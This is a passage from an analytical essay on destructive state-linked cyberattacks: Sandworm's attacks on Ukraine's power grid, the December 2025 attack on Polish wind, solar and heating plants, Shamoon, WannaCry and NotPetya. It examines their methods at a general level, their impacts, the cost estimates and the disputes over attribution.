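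The group caused its next known blackout without such specialised malware. Mandiant responded to the incident, and its analysts Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) reported in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* that the attackers probably tripped a substation's breakers by living off the land, which means using tools already present on the victim's systems. They had got into a hypervisor, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine. One of those virtual computers ran MicroSCADA, a program operators use to control substations.

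According to Help Net Security's *Sandworm hackers incapacitated Ukrainian power grid amid missile strike*, the attackers loaded a disc image onto the system on 10 October and used it to start a program that is part of MicroSCADA. They sent the program commands to switch off substations, which it carried out as it would have for an operator. Sandworm no longer had to write software for the grid's protocols, because the victim's own software already handled them.

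The preparation was shorter than in 2015. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques* reports that the intruders were inside by June at the latest. That was about four months before the blackout, and they may have had access to the control software for up to three of those months. Two days after the blackout, they released a wiper in the office network, partly to destroy evidence. It did not affect the hypervisor or the virtual control computer, the two machines that investigators would most want to examine.

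The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) calls the outage temporary. Mandiant did not name the victim or say how many customers lost power or for how long. Russia was also bombarding the grid that day, and ZeroSecurity (2023) counts 84 cruise missiles and 24 drone attacks against 20 cities. To Ukrainians without electricity that evening, the strikes were a much more obvious cause than the hack.

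### Poland: thirty wind and solar farms and two heating plants

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and an unrelated manufacturing company. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* calls this the first major coordinated attack on smaller, scattered energy sources. Earlier attacks in Ukraine targeted control centres and substations that carry power to whole districts.

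According to CERT Polska, every affected wind or solar site had a combined firewall and remote-access gateway that was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Operators in the industry often use the same passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many of them. Once inside, the attackers looked for remote terminal units, the small computers that grid operators use to monitor and control substations remotely. Many of these units still had their factory passwords.

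The attackers disabled these terminal units in different ways depending on the make. On Hitachi models, they installed firmware with 240 bytes of meaningless data where the program starts, so the unit crashed and restarted endlessly. On units from the Polish company Mikronika, they ran a command to delete every file. They also reset the communication devices next to the terminal units and gave them unreachable network addresses to delay the repair. They had automated part of the work, but crudely. The attack went through the devices in order of network address, and if it failed on one, it stopped for that part of the network.

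The wind turbines and solar panels kept generating because they do not depend on the terminal units. The grid operators lost the readings and remote commands that those units carry.

One of the two heating plants supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders were active in its network between March and July, and again late in the year. During the first period they copied the database of all the company's user accounts. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was behind both periods of activity. On 29 December the attackers deployed a wiper that ESET calls DynoWiper. It had already started on more than 100 machines when security software detected that it was altering decoy files and stopped it. The attackers changed the code and rebuilt the wiper twice within an hour that afternoon, but ESET thinks both new versions also failed.

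The attackers managed to stop machinery at the smaller plant. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they used a wind farm's mobile router to enter a private data network belonging to the local grid operator, where they found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default administrator password. They began scanning the network on 18 December and connected to three of the plant's Siemens controllers on 25 December. On 29 December they switched controllers to "stop" and locked them with a new password, which shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment.

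At about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, the operators began resetting the controllers to their factory settings and reloading the programs from backups. They thought they were fixing a contractor's mistake. The plant reported the stoppage only for information, but CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day.

The early official account was therefore too optimistic. In mid-January the Polish government (2026) said there had been "no blackout or other negative consequences", and ESET knew of no successful disruption. CERT Polska did not publish the stoppage at the second plant until August. Unexplained failures elsewhere could have had similar causes that no one checked for.

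### Two readings of the same attack

ESET's case for Sandworm and CERT Polska's case for Static Tundra rest partly on different evidence. ESET studied the script that spread DynoWiper as well as the wiper itself. DynoWiper skips certain folders and treats small and large files differently, much like a wiper that Sandworm used against a Ukrainian financial institution the month before. ESET also knows of no other group that has recently used wipers against targets in the European Union. However, ESET acknowledges that Sandworm usually operated covertly in Poland, either spying or disguising a wiper as ransomware.

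ESET did not see how the intruders first got in. It suggests that another group may have broken in and handed over the access, as a group called UAC-0099 did for Sandworm in Ukraine in 2025. This would reconcile the two attributions if the attackers had used Static Tundra's servers and routers only for the break-in. But CERT Polska found that the overlap includes the connections used to spread the wiper and destroy server disks. Either Static Tundra did the damage itself, which would be its first publicly known destructive attack, or the two groups cooperated beyond handing over access.

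Dragos, which helped respond to the attack, attributes it with moderate confidence to a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska's evidence seems somewhat stronger than a resemblance between wipers because it covers more stages of the operation. Still, one group can use servers that another has hijacked.

### Why the lights stayed on in Poland

The attackers had enough access at the wind and solar farms to threaten generation as well as remote control, but CERT Polska concluded that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* gives a second-hand figure of about 1.2 gigawatts for the capacity involved, or roughly 5 per cent of national output.

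An incident in Germany helps explain how a grid can lose that much. On the evening of 1 September 2026, suspected saboteurs knocked five power plant units with a combined capacity of 4.2 gigawatts offline near a substation in the Rhineland, but consumers did not lose power. The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* quotes the blackout expert Herbert Saurugg, who explains that European operators run the grid to survive the failure of any single line, transformer or generating unit, and keep reserves to make up the loss. Saurugg says an attacker would have to disable several critical components in different regions at the same time to exhaust those reserves.

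The choice of target matters more than the number of megawatts. Other generators can replace a wind farm that stops, but a town goes dark when somebody opens the breakers between it and the grid, however much electricity is available elsewhere. The Ukrainian attacks hit fewer sites than the Polish one, but they hit the part of the system where an intruder gets the most effect per device.

### Reports from 2026

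Apart from the Caracas blackout in January, which coincided with an American military operation, the clearest new case is from Britain. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that suspected Iranian hackers shut down a power plant for four days, which would be much longer than any of the Ukrainian blackouts. But Power Technology's *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (2026) describes the victim as an unnamed small-scale generator and relies on newspaper reports. A generator can be offline for days without customers noticing, so the case is weak evidence about Iran's ability to cause a blackout.

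The outages in Tel Aviv and other Israeli cities on 26 November probably weren't caused by a cyberattack either. The Times of India reported one and asked in its headline whether Iran was responsible, but Industrial Cyber Brief's *Report claims cyberattack caused blackout across several Israeli cities* (2026) noted that the newspaper had no confirmed attacker or method. The electricity company blamed a short circuit at a generating unit, according to UA.News' *A blackout occurred in Israel due to a short circuit* (2026), and nothing published so far contradicts that explanation.

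### Have ten years of practice produced larger effects?

The attacks are hard to compare in size because some sources give the number of customers affected, others give megawatts, and neither figure is public for two of the attacks.

| Event | What it interrupted | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Supply from three distributors | About 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours |
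| Kyiv, December 2016 | Supply through one transmission substation | About 200 megawatts | About 1 hour |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | Nothing; defenders stopped it | None | None |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Supply from substations | Unpublished | Unpublished; "temporary" |
| Poland, December 2025 | Remote control at 30 or more sites; one steam turbine | No customers lost power or heat | Short stoppage of the turbine |
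| Britain, 2026 (press reports) | One small generator | Unpublished | 4 days |
| Germany, September 2026 (suspected physical sabotage) | Five power plant units | 4,200 megawatts; no customers lost power | Planned return from the next day to the weekend |

Missile strikes have cut power to far more Ukrainians than the 2015 hack did. On 17 November 2022, after another wave of Russian strikes, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that more than ten million Ukrainians were without electricity. His figure is a wartime estimate, and the 2015 figure counts customers, which are usually households or businesses rather than individuals. If each customer stood for two or three people, the hackers cut off about half a million, or a twentieth as many. The difference in lasting damage is even greater, because crews in 2015 could restore power by closing breakers, while a transformer destroyed by a missile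 has to be replaced.

No later attack in Ukraine or Poland is known to have cut off more electricity than the first two, in 2015 and 2016, so practice has not visibly made the attackers better at interrupting supply. The 2016 attack may have affected more people than the 2015 one, since it cut power equal to a fifth of Kyiv's consumption, but it ended sooner.

The attackers did get better at other things. They hit three companies in 2015 and more than 30 sites in one day in 2025. They also got faster, needing at least six months inside the Ukrainian distributors, about four months in 2022, and only eleven days in Poland between the first scan of the private network and the stopped turbine. The eleven days overstate their improvement, because they had already broken into the wind farm and a default password let them into the plant. They also broke more equipment. Dragos told The Hacker News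 (2026) that the Polish attack disabled key equipment beyond repair. Replacing small controllers is a nuisance for the owner, but it is far less damage than Slowik thinks Sandworm wanted to cause in 2016.

Four or five cases are too few to separate the effect of the attackers' ability from the effects of other changes. Ukraine's defenders had also gained years of practice, and they stopped at least one attack that might have been large. Once Russia was firing missiles at power stations, it had less need for hackers to switch them off. Sandworm also kept doing easier work. In 2025 alone, ESET investigated more than ten destructive incidents by the group, nearly all in Ukraine.

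These cases do not establish an upper limit either. Software can act on many sites at once, and Saurugg thinks simultaneous failures in several places would overwhelm a grid. He considers a loss of 3 gigawatts manageable, based on recent experience. According to t3n's *Stand Deutschland vor einem Super-Blackout?* (2026), which summarises a report in the newspaper Die Zeit, a security flaw gave hackers indirect access to 8 gigawatts on the German grid. There was no blackout, and indirect access to that much capacity does not mean the hackers could have disconnected it all at once. But the figure is more than six times the capacity the attackers reached in Poland.

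## Shamoon and WannaCry: destructive code that spreads by itself

The attackers in Ukraine and Poland had to find a way into every company they wanted to disrupt. A worm spreads by itself, so its makers have much less of that work to do. Unlike Stuxnet, which left most of the computers it reached unharmed, Shamoon and WannaCry damaged ordinary computers wherever they ran. Shamoon hit Saudi Aramco in 2012, and WannaCry spread worldwide in 2017.

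### Thirty thousand computers at Saudi Aramco

Shamoon began erasing files on 15 August 2012. Tofino Security's *Shamoon Malware and SCADA Security* divides it into three parts. The first copied the malware to shared folders on the network and set it to start with Windows. The second listed files, erased them and overwrote them with corrupted pictures so that nobody could recover them. The third reported the damage. According to CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, the picture showed a burning American flag, and the reports went to a computer inside Aramco's network.

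The security company Palo Alto Networks found that Shamoon used stolen administrator credentials, which gave it the permission normally needed to copy a program to another computer and run it there. An administrator in a large firm can often log in to almost any machine, so the attackers needed no software flaw to move between computers.

Sources disagree about how the attackers first got in. CCDCOE blames an insider with privileged access, while Aramco said in a statement that the virus came from "external sources", as quoted in Dark Reading's *30,000 Machines Infected In Targeted Attack On Saudi Aramco*. Both accounts could be true if an insider released code that outsiders wrote, but that is a guess.

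Aramco said the attack hit about 30,000 workstations, which DV Hardware's *Saudi Aramco confirms 30,000 PCs hit in cyber attack* (2012) puts at three quarters of its computers. According to Smarter MSP, the company also shut down its internal network, email and internet access to stop the spread. Its main internal services took about twelve days to come back. Paganini's *Shamoon Reloaded* (2017) explains that oil production continued throughout because it ran on an isolated network. Shamoon spread through Windows file shares and administrators' accounts, and neither gave it access to the wells. The company itself is the source for the claim that production continued, though a halt in Saudi oil production would have been hard to hide.

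Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found enough errors in Shamoon's code to call its developers "skilled amateurs". The number of Aramco workstations the attack disabled was still about thirty times the number of centrifuges Iran removed after Stuxnet. That ratio overstates the damage, since Aramco could clean and reuse its workstations, but the attack does show that someone with the right passwords needs little skill to destroy data on a large scale.

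American intelligence suspected Iran. According to Dark Reading's *Organizations In Saudi Arabia Reportedly Hit In Destructive New Shamoon Attacks*, some experts thought the aim was to deter Saudi Arabia from pumping more oil to replace Iranian deliveries reduced by sanctions. The motive may also have been imitation or revenge. Recorded Future's *Cyber Attacks in the Spin Cycle* reports that early analysts thought Shamoon resembled a data-erasing virus that had hit Iran's own oil industry that April. Shamoon did not disrupt Saudi oil production. If the aim was deterrence, it may still have worked as a warning, but nobody has shown that Saudi policy changed.

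In late 2016 Palo Alto Networks found new samples of the malware in an attack on at least one Saudi organisation. The samples again spread using stolen administrator credentials. The attackers could reuse four-year-old code because it relied on the way companies manage Windows computers, which security updates don't change. But they had to steal new credentials for each target, because Aramco's passwords wouldn't work at another company.

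### WannaCry and the leaked exploit

WannaCry was ransomware, malicious code that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It started spreading at about 8 a.m. UTC on Friday 12 May 2017. It needed no passwords because it used EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for the part of Windows that shares files between machines. EternalBlue could make an unpatched computer run code sent to it over the network, without anyone opening an email or clicking on anything.

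EternalBlue allegedly came from the NSA. *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's study for the security company Sophos, recounts that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole and leaked it. Domain Incite dates the leak to April 2017. Microsoft had patched the flaw on 14 March, so EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when other attackers got hold of it, and WannaCry could infect only machines whose owners had not installed the patch. Mackenzie found that more than 97 per cent of detections came from Windows 7, for which the patch was available, although many reports at the time blamed the obsolete Windows XP.

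Each infected machine tried other computers on its local network and random addresses on the internet. When it found a vulnerable computer, it copied WannaCry to it and ran it, and the new victim did the same. The usual estimate is that more than 200,000 computers were infected. Estimates of the number of countries affected range from at least 100 to more than 150, the figure in BBC News' *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack*. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, whose employee stopped the outbreak, estimates that the ransomware disrupted a few hundred thousand systems and that the worm later got into another two to three million without harming them. These numbers are rough because a whole company can share one internet address and one laptop can use several in a week.

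The evidence for state involvement was thin at first. The researcher Neel Mehta noticed that a WannaCry version from February 2017 shared a function with malware from Lazarus, a group often linked to North Korea. In both programs, the function disguised the malware's traffic as ordinary encrypted traffic and made the same peculiar mistakes. Kryptos Logic found the match interesting but pointed out that a third party could have copied the method. National Health Executive, a trade magazine, later wrote that the attack had "since been blamed on elite North Korean hackers".

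If the February version was an early stage of the same project, preparation took at least three months, and adding the leaked exploit took at most six weeks of that. That is very fast for an attack on this scale, but only because someone else had already found the flaw and written reliable code to exploit it. Kryptos Logic concludes that one person with public tools could now do as much damage as a state. This seems right, but it leaves open whether that person could aim the damage at chosen targets.

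The ransom was $300 per machine, so 200,000 paying victims would have brought in $60 million. The actual income was probably a small fraction of that. WannaCry gave every victim the same three Bitcoin addresses, and Mackenzie writes that the attackers neither monitored the payments nor supplied a decryption tool. Paying therefore achieved nothing, though victims occasionally still paid in 2019. If the attackers had a purpose other than money, it remains unclear.

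### Eighty hospital trusts

The best-documented victim is England's National Health Service (NHS), which the attackers had not specifically targeted. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack affected at least 80 of 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances or mental health services. WannaCry locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection. Some had switched off their email and other systems because central advice came too late, and others depended on data from an infected trust. As at Aramco, the victims' own efforts to contain the worm caused part of the disruption.

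NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at 19,494. Five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere. The worm also infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about one per cent of the total. Some scanners had Windows XP built in, and the hospitals could not update them without the manufacturer.

The people who wrote WannaCry didn't need to know how a scanner works to put it out of service. *Consumer, Commercial and Industrial IoT (In)Security* (2021) reports that a later variant halted a production line at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Interrupting a physical service this way takes much less work than the engineering behind Stuxnet, because the attacker only has to disable a Windows computer that the service depends on. But the attacker can't choose which services stop.

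The usual estimate of WannaCry's cost to the NHS, £92 million, rests on assumptions. It comes from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018), which assumed that the NHS lost one per cent of a week's care, worth £19 million, and added £73 million for computer support, based on assumptions about how many technicians the trusts needed. The department warned that nobody had systematically collected data on either. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used hospital records instead. Admissions at infected trusts fell by about 6 per cent, and the lost activity there was worth £5.9 million. Deaths in emergency departments did not rise, though the researchers call this a crude measure of harm. Their total doesn't contradict the department's, because they left out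 GP practices and computer support.

Most of this was avoidable. NHS Digital, the NHS's technology agency, had sent alerts in March and April asking trusts to install Microsoft's patch, but it could not force them to. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

### The domain that stopped it

MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is a first-hand account by Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who ended the outbreak. He came home from lunch at about half past two that Friday to find reports of NHS systems failing across the country. He ran a copy of WannaCry on a test machine and saw it contact a web domain that nobody had registered. He registered it for about ten dollars. He did this routinely, having registered several thousand such domains in the previous year to track infected computers.

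He didn't know how WannaCry used the domain. Every new copy tried to connect to it before doing anything else, and shut itself down if the connection succeeded. Otherwise, it encrypted the files and began to spread. The connection had always failed while the domain was unregistered, but now it succeeded everywhere.

A kill switch is a condition that makes malicious code stop, but WannaCry's may have been meant to help it avoid analysis. Researchers study malware on isolated test systems, some of which fake a reply from any web address. A reply from a domain that did not exist would have been a sign of such a system, and WannaCry could then quit before researchers saw what it did. Hutchins and Mackenzie both think this is more likely than a deliberate way to halt the attack.

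The fix could not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and *Ransomware* (2022) notes that the worm could still spread to and encrypt machines that had no internet connection and so could not reach the domain. Kryptos Logic also had to keep the domain online while other hackers flooded its servers with traffic. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that checked a different domain, which Check Point registered.

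A version that bypassed the kill switch had already appeared on 14 May. Somebody had edited the finished program, but the archive containing the encryption code was corrupt in their copy, so this version spread without locking any files. That is partly why there was no second damaging outbreak in May 2017. This version later became the most common one. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the variants still circulating in late 2018, and every one had both the bypass and a corrupt archive. These broken copies even gave some protection, because the original skips machines that are already infected.

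A state that wanted to keep control of a worm could build in a kill switch on purpose. WannaCry suggests this would be a poor form of control, because others can study the code and trigger the switch, or edit the program and remove it.

### When a worm runs out of machines

The timing of the registration mattered because a worm grows exponentially at first. Suppose that a million vulnerable machines are reachable from the internet, that one of them is infected, and that the number of infected machines doubles every 30 minutes. As the worm spreads, more of the machines it finds already have it, so growth slows in proportion to the share still uninfected. With N vulnerable machines, the number infected after n of the initial doubling times is

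I = 2ⁿ / (1 + (2ⁿ − 1) / N)

| Hours | If doubling never slowed | With one million vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 16,000 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 62,000 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 512,000 |
| 12 | 16.8 million | 944,000 |
| 13 | 67.1 million | 985,000 |

For the first eight hours the limit makes almost no difference. By the tenth hour, steady doubling would have infected every vulnerable machine, while the slowing worm has reached half of them, and nearly all of them three hours later. Registering a domain at the seventh hour would hold the damage to 16,000 machines, compared with about thirty times as many at the tenth.

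Going by the times Hutchins gave, he registered the domain between five and a half and nine and a half hours after WannaCry began to spread, but how quickly infections doubled is unknown. He told TechCentral that 5,000 or 6,000 systems were contacting the domain at first and 200,000 within an hour, which would mean doubling every 12 minutes if the whole increase came from new infections. But many of the machines had probably been infected before the domain went live.

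The formula also assumes that infected machines attack at a steady rate. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) used 15 recorded WannaCry attacks to compare models of the worm's spread within a local network. Infected machines paused for irregular periods between attacks, and a model that allowed for dormant and recovered machines fitted the records better than the simple one used here.

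### Inside one network and across the internet

A worm that guesses internet addresses at random misses nearly every time. There are about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, so if a million machines are vulnerable, roughly one guess in 4,300 succeeds. In an office where 200 of the 250 local addresses belong to unpatched computers, four out of five local guesses succeed. The worm infects those 200 machines almost at once, but it must then reach other networks to keep spreading.

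WannaCry entered NHS organisations over the internet and through the broadband network that connects NHS sites, then spread across their internal networks. The National Audit Office found that organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected. Properly managed firewalls would have kept WannaCry out even where the computers inside were unpatched. Shamoon relied on stolen credentials that worked only inside its target's network, so it could disable three quarters of one company's computers but could not spread worldwide.

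Patching leaves fewer machines to infect and slows the worm's spread. If owners in the example patch nine machines out of ten, only one guess in 43,000 succeeds and the doubling time rises from 30 minutes to five hours. The worm then needs about 83 hours to reach half of the remaining 100,000 machines, compared with ten hours to reach half of the original million. Defenders can patch many more machines in that time. By the evening of 14 May 2017, two days after the WannaCry outbreak began, 44 per cent of English GP practices had installed the necessary patches.

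EternalBlue remained useful to attackers after WannaCry. NotPetya reused it the following month, and in August 2019 Sophos still blocked 4.3 million attempted WannaCry infections, all on unpatched machines, though that figure counts attempts rather than computers. But a new worm using the same exploit would now have far fewer computers to infect and would spread much more slowly. To match WannaCry's speed, an attacker would need a new flaw in equally common software. Kryptos Logic thinks the damage would have been far worse if someone had released WannaCry before Microsoft's patch existed, because even careful owners would have had nothing to install.

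## NotPetya: the costliest attack and its loss of control

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, and used the same exploit, EternalBlue. WannaCry could infect only computers without Microsoft's patch, but NotPetya could take down a company's network even if the company had installed every patch. Sandworm, the GRU group behind the blackouts in Ukraine, aimed NotPetya at Ukrainian organisations, but it also stopped container terminals in New Jersey and left the American drug company Merck unable to fill orders for some vaccines.

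### Entry through a tax program

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, accounting software made by the Ukrainian firm Intellect Services. *Pirates without Borders*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), reports that the Ukrainian government required vendors to use the program for tax reporting. Foreign companies with an office in Ukraine therefore had it too.

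Merck later sued its insurers, and the appeal ruling, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), quotes the company's reconstruction of the attack. Before 14 April 2017, the attackers had gained access to M.E.Doc's source code and the system that distributed its updates, and they added a backdoor, a hidden way in, to the updates. A Merck server in Ukraine automatically checked for new versions and received the altered ones. The attackers could then send it commands and collect information about the network, disguising the traffic as routine update checks.

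According to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*, the attackers used stolen credentials to make M.E.Doc's update server pass connections on to their own server. SecurityWeek reported that ESET thought the attackers must have had time to learn the program, which takes up about 1.5 gigabytes when installed, because they hid the backdoor so well. Getting into Intellect Services was probably easier. The firm had last updated one of its servers in February 2013, Ukrainian authorities found.

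That detail comes from *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's study of Russian cyber operations, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian security experts. He dates the start of the work to December 2016, when Sandworm released an earlier self-spreading worm. Between January and March, the group tested a similar supply-chain route on two financial institutions. In May it sent different malware through M.E.Doc, which hit 134 victims and may have been a rehearsal. Preparation therefore took about six months, compared with the 31 months Maschmeyer counts for the Kyiv blackout of 2016. The group saved time by adapting existing ransomware called Petya and reusing EternalBlue.

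### Why patched computers fell

The update put NotPetya on a company's M.E.Doc computer whether or not that computer had Microsoft's patch. From there, NotPetya used EternalBlue to spread to unpatched machines. To reach patched ones, it used Mimikatz, a tool already common among hackers that finds administrators' passwords in a computer's memory.

Suppose an office has 1,000 computers, all fully patched, and one of them runs M.E.Doc. A technician logged in to that computer earlier, and the technician's password is still in its memory. The same password works on the other 999, so NotPetya can log in to each of them as the technician. If the password works on only 50 machines, some of those may hold other administrators' passwords, which NotPetya could use to spread further. Shamoon had also spread with administrators' credentials, but its makers had to steal them beforehand, while NotPetya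 collected them as it spread.

In a Microsoft study, *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis*, Gofman (2017) described how NotPetya spread over internal networks and called its methods "sophisticated and well tested". A multinational's internal network may connect offices in dozens of countries, so one infected server in Ukraine could infect the headquarters.

### A ransom note without a key

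NotPetya was in practice a wiper, although infected computers showed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin. A real ransomware gang keeps a key for each victim so that it can sell decryption. Crosignani and his co-authors write that NotPetya was not designed to keep track of the decryption codes. ESET, which called the group TeleBots at the time, concludes in *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) that the attackers wanted to cause damage and did all they could to make decryption very unlikely.

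Maschmeyer writes that the Bitcoin address did not exist either. That is hard to reconcile with the New Jersey court's account, in which experts for both sides agreed that victims paid thousands of dollars within hours. Paying could not recover the files. The ransomware disguise probably made the attack look like crime for a while, and it gave Russia something to cite when it denied responsibility.

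### Ninety seconds at Merck

NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. If the infection began on a single server, the number of infected computers doubled about every seven seconds at first. The next doubling took three and a half minutes, presumably because the worm was running out of machines it could reach. Merck's technicians would have had to disconnect the network within five minutes to save half of the computers the company eventually lost, whereas Marcus Hutchins had hours to find WannaCry's kill switch.

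In Ukraine, police confirmed that NotPetya had affected more than 2,000 companies, according to Cisco Talos. Maschmeyer puts the number of disabled computers at 500,000, but this is one anonymous expert's estimate, extrapolated from the companies he had helped clean up. The attack reached at least 64 countries.

NotPetya mostly infected computers in Ukraine, but most of the known financial losses were in other countries. The highest estimate of Ukraine's losses is about $560 million, while eight foreign companies alone reported $1.8 billion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites ESET for the claim that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, which can hardly refer to money. Other writers cite ESET for a similar share of infections, 75 per cent, which is much more plausible.

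### How Maersk recovered

Maersk, the Danish shipping group, had to reinstall 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. The computers, phones and gate system at its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey stopped working, and staff switched to paper documents.

The hardest loss to repair was the domain controllers, the servers that check user accounts and passwords in a Windows network. Without them nobody can log in normally, even on a freshly installed PC. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history* recounts that Maersk had about 150 of them and no backups. Domain controllers copy account data to one another, which protects a company if a few break but not if a worm corrupts them all at once. Maersk found one intact controller, in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline just before NotPetya arrived. Crosignani and his co-authors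 write that Maersk could restore its networks only because of that power cut.

The reinstallation took ten days, at nearly 5,000 machines a day. Maersk's volume fell by only 20 per cent because employees handled the rest manually. Manual work had also limited the disruption in the Ukrainian blackouts. Maersk estimated its losses, including lost revenue and the cost of restoring its systems, at about $300 million, or about one per cent of its annual revenue.

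### Losses at other companies

Crosignani and his co-authors searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit directly. They settled on eight whose trading partners they could also identify.

| Company | Reported loss (millions of dollars) | What NotPetya disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | 670 | Manufacturing, research and sales |
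| FedEx | 400 | Orders, deliveries and invoices at TNT Express, its European subsidiary |
| Maersk | 300 | Shipping and port terminals |
| Mondelez | 180 | Worldwide logistics for its food products |
| Reckitt Benckiser | 117 | Production, shipping and invoicing at several sites |
| Nuance | 92 | Dictation and transcription services for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | 43 | Email at several sites; some sales delayed |
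| WPP | 15 | Limited damage, because its systems were not fully integrated |
| Total | 1,817 | |

TNT was still using manual processes six weeks after the attack. Merck's $670 million figure covers only 2017, and the company claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*. The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". A court ruled in May 2023 that the exclusion did not apply to this attack, but did not decide who was behind it.

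### Where the $10 billion comes from

The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide cost is $10 billion. Journalists generally attribute this figure to a White House assessment but give no breakdown or method. In February 2018, the White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia* (Sobczak, 2018), which reports that statement, puts the damage only at "billions of dollars".

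In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, tried to trace the estimated losses to named victims. He counts up to $560 million for Ukraine, $1.7 billion for Merck, $1 billion for FedEx, $300 million for Maersk and $1.3 billion for several other companies. These add up to about $4.9 billion, only half of the estimate.

Even that half is generous, because his figures for Merck and FedEx are more than twice what the companies reported for the attack. The Merck figure includes $275 million of cyber insurance, although SecurityWeek says the company had no separate cyber policy. With the companies' own figures, his total drops to about $3.2 billion. He also assumes that victims who disclosed no loss had lost very little. If so, it is hard to say who lost the missing $5 billion. The assumption is weaker for hospitals, government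 agencies and private firms, which don't report to shareholders. A few billion dollars of direct losses are well documented, and $10 billion is possible but unproven.

NotPetya may not have been the costliest attack, either. Johansmeyer's list of state operations includes Yaha, a worm from 2002 and 2003 that he attributes to India. He says it caused about $20 billion of damage after inflation, as much as NotPetya and WannaCry together. But damage estimates for old worms deserve at least as much suspicion as the one for NotPetya.

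### Losses passed on to customers

When Maersk's terminals stopped, companies waiting for containers lost money too. Crosignani and his co-authors used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared the change in these firms' profits after the attack with the change at firms of similar size in the same country and industry. For example, if two American makers of medical equipment are about the same size and one ships with Maersk while the other uses Evergreen, the second's profits show roughly how the first would have done without NotPetya.

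This comparison has an advantage over asking companies what they lost. A firm's own poor security might explain why it suffered more than others in the attack, but it can't easily explain why the firm's shipping company was hit. Profits at the two groups had also moved in parallel before 2017.

Customers' annual operating profit, as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison firms, a drop equal to a quarter of the typical firm's profit. The whole effect came from customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry, whose profits fell by 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The study found no significant effect on the customers' own customers or on suppliers, perhaps because suppliers could still deliver their goods or sell them to someone else.

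The affected firms used up cash and drew on their bank credit lines at higher interest rates, but they did not cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had formed 13 to 15 per cent more new relationships with alternative suppliers than comparable firms. In 2018 they were more likely to drop the disrupted supplier.

The study puts the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion lost by the eight companies themselves. *Pirates without borders* (2023), the version in the Journal of Financial Economics, repeats the fourfold figure. The authors call their estimate conservative, but the conversion into dollars is doubtful. The averages in the 2020 paper imply that the customers together earned about $560 billion a year, and 1.3 per cent of that is $7.3 billion. But the measured fall was 1.3 percentage points of assets, not 1.3 per cent of earnings. The customers had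 combined assets of about $9 trillion, so their loss would be nearly $120 billion, far too much for a few weeks' disruption at eight suppliers.

The likely explanation is that the statistical average gives small and giant customers equal weight, and small customers lost a much larger share of their profits. The finding that customers with few alternatives suffered is therefore better supported than the multiple of four. Adding the $7.3 billion to the direct losses does not confirm the $10 billion figure, because nobody has shown that the figure includes customers' losses.

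### What Russia gained

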